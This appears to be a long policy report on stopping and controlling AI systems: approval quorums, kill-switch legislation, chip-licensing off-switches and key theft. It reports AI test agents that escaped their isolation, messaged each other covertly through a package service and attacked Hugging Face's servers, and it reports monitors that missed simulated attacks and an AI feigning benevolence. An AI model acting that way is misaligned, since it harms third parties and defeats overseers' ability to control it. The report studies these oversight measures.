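Publishing the weights can also remove safeguards that key-holders assume are part of the model. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's generally available Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation. Fable 5 is safer for general use because separate programs monitor its traffic and block more kinds of dangerous request. Those programs run on Anthropic's servers and aren't in the weight files. Two key-holders who approved the release of "Fable 5" would also be releasing Mythos 5, even though the request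 named the right files and both signatures were valid.

Those key-holders would learn little about a model with published weights from safety tests of its hosted version. Anthropic requires tests showing that realistic attackers are very unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from its more capable models. It warns that these tests may be difficult or impossible to pass for a model whose weights are public, because further training would probably remove the safeguards.

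Occasional mistakes by key-holders also cost more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they wrongly approve any given harmful request. Over 20 such requests, the chance of at least one wrongful approval is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the requests are for temporary access and nobody copies the weights out, the company can end the access when it discovers the mistake, so the damage depends on how quickly it notices. If the requests are for publication, a single wrongful approval is permanent, and refusing the other 19 does not reduce the harm.

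A release can go wrong without an attacker. A development team may have dozens of versions of the same model, including early ones without safety training, and an employee might attach the wrong one to a release. The signatures would still be valid, so before the upload begins, somebody has to check that the hash in the request belongs to the intended version.

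## Shutdown: who must approve stopping and who must approve restarting

A company usually loses only time by waiting for signatures before it publishes a model, but if it waits for them before stopping a system that is doing damage, the damage continues.

An engineer might notice at 3 a.m. that AI agents in a test have started breaking into another company's servers. If two of three key-holders must approve a shutdown and the engineer is one of them, he or she has to wake a colleague, explain the problem and wait for a signature. If one colleague is on a flight and the other thinks it is a false alarm, the engineer cannot stop the agents.

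Without the quorum, though, a thief with one stolen security key or an employee with a grudge could switch off a model that customers depend on. Rival states may also have a motive, since Thiergart and colleagues expect them to want either to acquire the most advanced models or to stop others from having them.

### What a quorum costs in an emergency

Each additional required signature makes a timely stop less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each key-holder has a 60% chance of answering a night-time call within 30 minutes, whatever the others do.

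| Who must approve the stop | Chance of enough answers within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Any one of three | 93.6% |
| Two of three | 64.8% |
| Three of five | 68.3% |
| All three of three | 21.6% |

Key-holders can also block a stop by refusing to approve it. Two refusals block a stop under a 2-of-3 rule, and one is enough under a 3-of-3 rule. If any one key-holder may stop the system, all of them would have to refuse.

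NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* warns organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization, which it defines, "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety", but lets each organisation decide whether to require it. An earlier wording, reproduced in *AC 3(2)*, a reference page from the security company Tenable, said that organisations do not require dual authorization in such cases.

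NIST also describes an *audited override*, which lets people in named roles bypass an access control under defined conditions, such as a threat to human life, while the system records what they did. A company that requires a quorum for shutdowns could give its duty engineer such an override, so that one person could stop the system in an emergency and answer for it afterwards.

### The nuclear "always/never" problem

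Designers of nuclear weapons have faced a similar conflict since early in the Cold War. The US Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. A lock that prevents unauthorised use can also delay or block authorised use.

The US military at first resisted such locks for that reason. Officials worried about American weapons at allied airfields, where a single sentry might be the only safeguard against a foreign pilot taking an armed bomb. The eventual solution was the *permissive action link*, which War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. Some early versions were combination locks that let two people each hold half the code. Later ones disabled the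 weapon after too many wrong attempts.

For decades, the US did not use these links on missiles aboard submarines at sea. A code might not have reached a submarine in time, and there was little risk of anyone capturing the weapons. The navy relied instead on a launch procedure that involved several keys and most of the crew. The choice of control therefore depended on whether a delay was tolerable as well as on how dangerous the weapon was.

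The handbook treats reliability, the chance that a weapon works as intended, as a separate requirement from safety, which concerns how it fails. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, the limit is one in a million.

Switches called *stronglinks* provide part of the protection. Each closes the electrical path only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. Other parts, called *weaklinks*, fail early in a fire or crash and leave the weapon unable to detonate. Many different events can therefore make the weapon safe, but arming it requires the right signals at two independent switches.

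The safe state for agents that are attacking someone's servers is to be stopped, which is a reason to make them easy to stop and hard to restart. This reasoning applies less well to a model that hospitals use every day, because stopping it could also hurt people.

### The stops that came late in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used an internal service for distributing software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. According to a congressman's letter to OpenAI (Casar, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents coordinated this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

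OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had earlier chances to stop the tests:

- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.
- On 5 July, a second alert led responders to evidence that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, and tests resumed on 7 July after repairs.
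- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Three days later, they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- On 19 July, a third alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention a missing signature at any of these points. The on-call staff considered stopping the test on 27 June and advised against it, so an easier way to stop it probably wouldn't have helped unless the company had also changed what staff were supposed to do when unsure.

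Stopping everything then took ten days. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version, which had been handling little traffic.

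A key-holder who signs an order to stop a model might therefore stop only the copies that someone has listed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its use of software that monitors models' written reasoning and their actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those who respond may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same rule for training runs.

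Under the rule, a severe alert now leads to a pause unless staff can find a harmless explanation, so the test pauses when they are unsure. In June, the test continued unless someone decided that the evidence justified stopping it.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let C be the cost of a needless pause and H the harm from letting a real incident continue. Pausing is the cheaper choice if the chance that the alert is real exceeds

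C / (C + H)

If a needless pause costs $1 million and a real incident would cause $100 million of harm, staff should pause whenever the chance of an incident is above about 1%. If the two amounts are equal, as they might be for a model that runs hospital services, the threshold is 50%. A rule that suits research experiments could therefore cause too many interruptions elsewhere.

Agents can do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, they uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and by 05:04 they had posted stolen credentials on their message board. If the upload had triggered an alert and staff had used the full hour allowed, the pause would have come at 05:35, about half an hour too late. But the agents had prepared the file at 03:12, and an alert then would have led to a pause by 04:12, before the upload. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team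 more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a one-hour limit would have been fast enough, but only because the warning came so early.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time, so that a test would stop even if no responder were available. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It repeated that aim in a letter to two members of Congress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

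An automatic stop avoids the wait for people, but it depends on the monitor detecting the misbehaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures don't show how often ordinary misbehaviour would escape detection. But they do suggest that a company with an automatic stop still needs people who can stop a system themselves.

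False alarms could also be frequent. If a monitor reviewed 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would stop ten harmless runs daily. OpenAI plans tiered responses, which would let it reserve automatic shutdown for the most serious alerts. Some proposals reverse the default, so that chips stop unless they receive a fresh signed licence.

### One operator or several keys

According to Axios, MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets one person halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking credentials can stop only the actions that require them.

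*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to stop an AGI that depends on several people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of intellectual work.) The model would compute on encrypted data that it couldn't interpret without the key. Each of n people would hold a share of the key, and at least m of them would have to take part before anyone could send the model a readable question or receive a readable answer. If the key-holders saw dangerous behaviour, they would destroy enough shares to leave fewer than m.

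Under a 5-of-7 rule, three key-holders could end the model's usefulness by destroying their shares, because only four shares would remain.

One reader replied that a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would achieve nearly the same thing. The post's author answered that using a physical switch is slow and reveals who holds the keys, which weakens security.

The complaint about speed is fair if people have to travel. If three key-holders live 20, 40 and 90 minutes from the building, a rule requiring two of them takes at least 40 minutes, and one requiring all three takes at least 90. But people can use security keys remotely, so the travel time comes from the location of the switch, not the physical keys. Key-holders who sign from home still have to answer the call and agree that a stop is necessary. The encrypted design has the same delay and also sends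 every ordinary question and answer through a quorum, which the author acknowledges would be a bottleneck.

The danger of exposing the key-holders' identities depends on how many of them must act to stop the system. If any one of seven key-holders can stop it, someone who wants to keep it running has to silence all seven. If a stop requires five, silencing three is enough. In the forum design, three people can destroy enough shares to force a stop, so an attacker would have to silence five. A company that requires a large quorum for stopping therefore has more reason to keep the names secret.

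Secrecy has drawbacks too. A company can't page key-holders it can't identify, and it can't easily tell when one has died or changed sides. Unlike a switch that cuts the power, which leaves the weights intact, the forum design also makes a mistaken stop permanent, because nobody can recover the model's readable output once too many shares are gone.

Neither version helps if the key-holders see no reason to act. The reader who proposed the server-room switch also suggested a capable AI might persuade everyone it was benevolent until people used it to run the world. The author agreed with another reader that people were the weakest link and called the scheme a marginal improvement over a physical switch.

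### Easy to stop, harder to restart

The possible rules differ in how long they take and in which mistakes they make more costly.

| Rule | Who proposes or uses it | Delay before a stop | If the stop is a mistake | If the stop is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person may stop | MuleSoft's product, according to Axios | The time one person takes to notice and act | One careless or malicious person can cause an outage | Works if at least one person acts |
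| A quorum must stop | *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* | The time until the last required person acts | Unlikely, because several people must be wrong | Absent or unwilling key-holders can block it |
| Software stops automatically | A stated goal of OpenAI | Possibly seconds after detection | Frequent false alarms interrupt useful work | Fails if the monitor misses the problem |
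| One person stops, a quorum restarts | A logical possibility | The same as for one person | The outage lasts until the quorum approves a restart | Works if at least one person acts, and nobody can restart alone |

OpenAI has moved partway towards the last rule, since its plans list stopping an activity and restoring it as separate decisions. It hasn't announced how many people must approve either one.

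Stopping and restarting warrant different approval rules because people have different information when they make each decision. During an alert, staff may have only a few lines of suspicious activity to go on and half an hour to decide. By the time someone asks for a restart, investigators can explain what happened and what they have fixed, and key-holders can check that explanation before they sign. On 7 July, for example, a second approver could have consulted the responders to the June alert, who already knew about the message board.

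A restart quorum needs a way to enforce its decisions, and two measures in OpenAI's response could provide one. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It also moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect the weights. Nobody can restart a model without its weights, so restricting access to them can also control restarts, but only if staff have found every copy, including any still loaded on a running machine.

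The main drawback is that false stops last longer. If staff stop a system by mistake 12 times a year and each restart takes four hours to approve, the system is down for 48 hours, or about 0.5% of the year. If the quorum takes a day to approve each restart, that rises to 3.3%. A research team could probably tolerate either, but a hospital might not. A disgruntled employee could also exploit the rule by stopping the system again after each restart. The company would then have to remove that person's power to stop it, which is another reason to record who ordered each stop.

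### The AI Kill Switch Act

A company's own rules don't settle when a government may order a stop. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require certain companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop a model from producing answers,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and
- shut the system down.

The bill covers systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment.

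In writing them, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. These measures could make a mistaken order less harmful. For example, if a hospital's software can switch to an older model, stopping the new one would mostly reduce the quality of the service rather than interrupt it.

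The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither official has to consent, so this is not a quorum. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of covered incident: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, a system hiding its actions or abilities from monitoring, and loss of control.

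Companies would have 15 days to report such an incident after learning of it. In July, OpenAI's agents took only three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers, so a company can't rely on a government order to stop a fast-moving attack. Its own staff or software would have to act first.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the department decided. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

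Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be roughly 15 times that revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could keep running the system for a penalty of around 15% of revenue. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

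The text leaves out several details that matter for a key gate, including how a company should confirm that an order is genuine. A forged order could cause the kind of outage that a quorum is meant to prevent, but a company that spent hours phoning officials to check might break its duty to comply as soon as practicable. A digital signature from the department would let the company check the order in seconds, if it already had the right public key.

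The bill also doesn't specify who at the company operates the switch, how many people must agree, how an order ends, or who may approve a restart. A company could comply with one duty engineer or with three of five key-holders, as long as the arrangement worked when an order arrived. The department would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, and those could fill some of the gaps.

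The bill probably would not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and systems that are offered to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. A lawyer might argue that the test stopped being structured once agents were attacking another company, but that would not resolve the problem that the model was unreleased.

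In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, which may give the idea a better chance there.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

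Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under Article 93 of the AI Act to order a company to limit, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that it offers in the EU. The Next Web reported in September that nobody outside the Commission could tell whether it had used this power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing on the matter.

The EU's power covers where a company may offer a model, and the American bill also covers whether the company can shut it down. A provider could withdraw a model from sale in Europe and still run it in its own laboratory or for customers elsewhere. The model behind most of the July attack was never on the market, so it could not have been withdrawn.

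## Chips that stop working without a fresh signed licence

The American bill and the European power both depend on a company carrying out an order. A company that defies the order, or a thief who has moved the hardware abroad, can keep running a model. Several researchers have therefore proposed building enforcement into AI chips, so that the chips stop working unless an outside authority keeps approving their use.

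In chip-licensing proposals, the chip generates a challenge and the licensing authority answers with a signed *licence*, which lets the chip keep working for a limited time. The chip's owner only passes messages between the two. This reverses the roles in a key gate, where the server sends the challenge and an engineer's security key answers it to approve a copy of the weights.

The authority stops a chip by withholding its next licence. An order to switch off might never arrive, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can keep it offline in a shielded room. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a time-limited licence is the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

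*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, takes the opposite approach, with a switch that responds to an authenticated "off" message. Forzani also tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences, but found that statistical analysis could detect them, so an owner who wanted to filter out the message would have a way to find it.

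### Nonce, licence and allowance

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for a licensed chip. It would contain thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*, each controlling a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Every block works in the same way:

1. When the power comes on, the block's *usage allowance* is zero and its operation doesn't work.
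2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and increases the allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the operation stops until another licence arrives.

An old licence doesn't work again because it answers a different nonce. Random nonces could still repeat by chance, so Petrie estimates the risk for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day and five years of use:

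10⁶ × 10³ × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an existing licence is about 10⁻²⁶. Petrie's paper gives 36 × 10¹² licences and a chance of 10⁻²⁵, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error makes no practical difference, because even with 300 billion new nonces, an attacker would have about 3 chances in 10¹⁵ of finding a match, and a match would unlock only one block for one allowance.

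This assumes the nonces are truly random. If a faulty generator repeated values, old licences would start working again. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a permanent counter instead.

How long a licence lasts determines how fast the authority can stop a chip. If licences last 24 hours and chips renew them at different times, withholding renewals stops a chip after 12 hours on average. OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so licensing is too slow to replace a company's own emergency stop. Licensing looks better suited to stolen chips, or to a developer that spends weeks ignoring an order.

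### Why one chip would need thousands of blocks

If a chip had a single checking circuit, an attacker would need to defeat only that circuit. Petrie would give each block its own security circuitry, so that an attacker has to defeat the blocks one by one. This circuitry would sit right beside the circuitry it controls, because tampering would then be likely to break both.

Suppose an attacker can bypass any one block without damage 99.9% of the time, and success on one block doesn't affect the others. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 is

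0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.0045%

or about one chip in 22,000. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with around $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips, so an attack that ruins most of the chips would be of little use.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

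*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to control AI hardware, describes 40,000 transistors per block as a tight budget. Smartcards and payment terminals have needed extra circuitry to protect against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the chip. Part of this objection doesn't apply to Petrie's main design, where the block holds only a public key, so measuring its power use would reveal no secret. Protection against voltage disturbances would still make the block larger.

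The calculation also fails if one flaw lets an attacker bypass every block. A mistake in the signature check would appear 10,000 times on each chip, much as a firmware flaw can affect every security key of one model. Petrie therefore suggests mixing blocks with different weaknesses. Some could use other signature methods, and others could share a secret key with the authority.

One variant uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and a licence consists of the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After about 100 licences, the authority has revealed at most 5,000 bits, so an attacker would know around 25 of the 50 and have to guess the rest. Petrie estimates that 2²⁵ guesses would take about a year at one guess per second. An attacker who could restart the block until it selected mostly known bits would need less time, so the block would also have to limit how often it generates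 a nonce.

Everyone who relies on the blocks must also trust the factory. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single checking technique gives enough protection.

### Keys that could unlock or disable every chip

Licensing puts great power in the authority's private key. Petrie considers three failures outside the chip:

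| Event | Consequence | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the key | The thief can issue unlimited licences | Require several independent parties to use the key, store it in hardware security modules, and use different keys for different batches of chips |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | The chips stop permanently | Keep encrypted backups in several places, use hardware security modules and guard the sites |
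| The network fails | The chips get no new licences | Issue licences that last for days, and prepare satellite links or drives that people can carry |

Every backup of the private key is another copy that could be stolen, and a theft would be harder to recover from than at IANA, which can switch to a new root key. Petrie would build the public key into the silicon so that nobody can misconfigure it, but then nobody can replace it on a chip already in use. A different key for each batch would limit the damage, though the manufacturer would have to alter the chip's production pattern for each batch.

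Longer licences only partly protect against a network failure. A chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power, so a data centre that lost both power and its connection in a storm couldn't restart using the days left on its licences.

The messages could also conflict with the limits on outgoing data that protect model weights. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes for a data centre with 100,000 chips. At 1 megabit per second, the slowest rate in the earlier example, sending them would take about 36 hours, so daily licences would expire before their replacements arrived. With 1,000 blocks per chip, it would take under four hours. Petrie acknowledges that operators of data centres without outside connections may worry that nonces could be used to smuggle data out.

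People could not approve each licence individually, because under Petrie's assumptions the authority would sign two billion a day, or about 23,000 a second. Key-holders could at most approve a list of chips or customers. Machines would then issue the licences, much as a key service releases decryption keys to approved servers.

Petrie leaves open who the authority should be, mentioning national regulators and the members of an international agreement as options.

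### Licensing through firmware or a separate processor

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that needs no new hardware if a chip already has certain security features. Its checks run in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Each licence specifies one chip, a licence number and how many clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

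A chip accepts a licence only if the licence's number is higher than any the chip has used before. The chip has to record that number in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of such memory. If a chip could record 100 licences over five years, each would have to last about 18 days.

Because these licences aren't tied to a fresh nonce, an owner could also stockpile them and keep using the chip after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licences. To guard against a leaked key, the chip could require signatures from, say, two-thirds of the approved regulators.

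Petrie expected a proof of concept to take about three months and thought deployment within a year was possible. The main weakness is that someone with physical access to the chip could attack the hardware beneath the firmware.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had current firmware and, where the rules required it, a valid licence. CNAS would start with firmware on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. The next versions would show visible signs if tampered with, for inspectors to find, and later ones would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections.

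CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator issue the licences. Petrie thinks the manufacturer probably should not issue them, because it might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would control what a chip can be used for as well as whether it runs. A separate *guarantee processor* would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can inspect data and instructions. A sealed enclosure surrounds both and erases their secret keys if someone tampers with it. A licence could then apply only to certain work, such as training runs above a given size. Signed updates could change the rules, and owners might have to install one every three months or so to keep the chip working.

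The original idea was for each device to enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without reporting its location or activity to any authority. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, because a chip can't detect a user's intentions and researchers can't yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a machine to check. They also expect early versions to need occasional inspections, since nobody could justify complete trust in an untested device.

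### Licences signed by several governments

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also consider licences that need signatures from several governments. A quorum for granting permission has the opposite effect to a quorum for stopping a system, because each additional required signature makes a stop easier. With five governments, the options include:

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Refusals needed to stop them |
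|---|---|
| Any one of five | Five |
| Three of five | Three |
| All five | One |

Under the strictest rule, a single government could halt every chip covered by the agreement. That may be tolerable for one large training run, where a refusal means delay, but it would be much harder to accept for chips that already run hospital services.

Some proposals would require this kind of approval only for training runs. In the versions Ansari reviews, a large run can't start until every required party has signed. These versions leave several questions open, including who would hold the keys, how the parties would choose the signatories, and what would happen if a signatory didn't respond.

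By analogy with a request to copy weights, the signature would also have to identify the training run, including at least the code, the data and a limit on computation. Otherwise, a developer could use an approval for one model to train another. Petrie mentions licences for particular weights or workloads only as future work. Even with a guarantee processor, a developer could train several smaller models separately and combine them into a system larger than the rules allow. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that regulators look for groups of similar runs taking place at the same time.

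### Working devices and paper designs

Ansari sorts the mechanisms into four levels, from currently deployable to speculative. The second-lowest, "requires R&D", is for plausible ideas without a working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's verdict in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Off switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely by not renewing their licences | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
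| Licensing large training runs | Deployable now through legal reporting rules, but hardware enforcement requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Ansari expects the least mature mechanisms to take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread. If chip companies had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years until chips with such hardware built in displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Ansari takes the development time from the CNAS report, which Aarne co-wrote.

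Simpler forms of hardware licensing already exist. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. According to Fist (2024), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module in November 2023 to demonstrate a way to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. Neither the product nor the demonstration has to withstand a government trying to unlock thousands of chips.

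*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, November 2026) reports a working gate for a small AI accelerator on a reconfigurable chip. The gate approves each computing job separately. An authority on another board encrypts the job's complete list of commands with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole list before passing any of it to the accelerator, then marks the approval as used.

In tests with a language model running on the accelerator, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent a second time. It added about ten microseconds per job, or roughly two milliseconds for one pass of the model, which takes 210 jobs. In a software simulation by El-Hadedy, a version that checked commands one at a time ran jobs assembled from parts of two approved ones. A gate for model weights could have the same flaw if it approved the parts of an action separately.

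El-Hadedy's tests exclude physical attacks and assume that nobody untrusted can reset the device. A reset would erase its record of used approvals. In a licensing scheme, the most likely attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip and can switch it off at any time. The gate also shares a secret key with the authority, so an owner who extracted that key could forge approvals.

Forzani's switch exists as verified chip-design code for two graphics processors and would occupy less than a millionth of a processor's area. Flexible guarantees are further from use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes them as conceptual and recommends developing simpler licensing in parallel. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, ask for about $30 million over three years to build a mature prototype, which they would hand to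 industry.

### Abuse by the authority

Whoever issues licences could use them to apply political pressure. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote disabling because it would give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, control over other countries' computing. The issuer could also favour established AI companies or cut off academic researchers.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues accept that a global scheme would have significant potential for abuse, and suggest several safeguards. One is to require several major states to approve every rule. Another is a *baseline ruleset*, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would let chips do small-scale or known safe work even without a licence. If a hospital's chips ran an approved model, refusing them a licence would then restrict them but not stop them.

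The baseline is a useful protection only if the authority can't easily take it away, but that also makes mistakes hard to correct. If someone finds a loophole, owners can decline the update that closes it. A model that experts approved as safe might also turn out to be dangerous.

The hardware could instead be used only to verify what owners do, which would give the authority no new power to stop anyone. States would then have to deal with violations by other means. CNAS argues that chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, since owners can prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest.

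American legislation has not so far required off switches in chips. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026 according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), aims to detect smuggled chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require a kill switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that even tracking mechanisms could give attackers new ways in, and says the bill would have officials assess whether chips also need a kill switch. Congress was still negotiating in mid-November whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

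### Mass outages

A normal security key matters only when someone wants to do something, but a licensed chip needs a successful renewal again and again. If renewal failed on one day in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure during five years of daily renewals would be

1 − 0.999^1,825 ≈ 84%

Licences that last several days give staff time to fix most failures, but they also make a shutdown slower. A manufacturing or design flaw in the blocks could also disable chips with valid licences. Petrie replies that chip companies already manage this risk for the many other ready-made components they build into their chips.

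A milder design would slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. That might be enough for staff to save their work, but a service with many users would still effectively go down.

### Chips already sold

Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. Petrie's firmware design partly addresses this problem, because owners could install it on chips they already have. A regulator could then check that owners had also blocked any return to the older firmware, which runs without a licence.

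The owners a regulator worries about most have the least reason to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it for favourable treatment in future purchases or for warranty coverage. Those incentives would influence a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but probably not a smuggler. Petrie and Aarne also consider adding hardware to existing servers, for example by replacing the component that connects them to the network, though an added part may be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

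Otherwise, regulators must wait for older chips to become uncompetitive. Petrie and Aarne expect that to take 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears, assuming the world's computing power keeps growing quickly. Ansari warns that developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability, and can increasingly spread training across distant sites. Unlicensed chips that are too slow for the most advanced models could therefore still train dangerous ones.

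## Stolen keys and routes around the gate

Older chips escape a licensing scheme because they run without checking for a licence. A gate run by key-holders can also have routes around it, and an attacker may be able to copy a key or abuse the process for replacing one. Most of the well-documented attacks of these kinds were on cryptocurrency companies, which guard large sums with m-of-n rules. Thieves have a strong motive to defeat those rules, and the movements of stolen coins are publicly recorded.

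### Two flaws in one maker's chips

Many security keys create private keys and sign with them inside a *secure element*, a small chip built to resist tampering. The German company Infineon supplies these chips to many brands. Researchers found a serious flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software in 2017 and another in 2024.

The 2017 flaw, known as ROCA, affected RSA, an older method for signatures and encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Infineon's software chose primes with a hidden pattern. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed how to use the pattern to compute private keys from public keys alone, without touching the devices. For a key of the common 2,048-bit length, the computation takes about 141 years on one processor core and costs $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing.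 The work is easy to divide, so 10,000 cores would finish in about five days.

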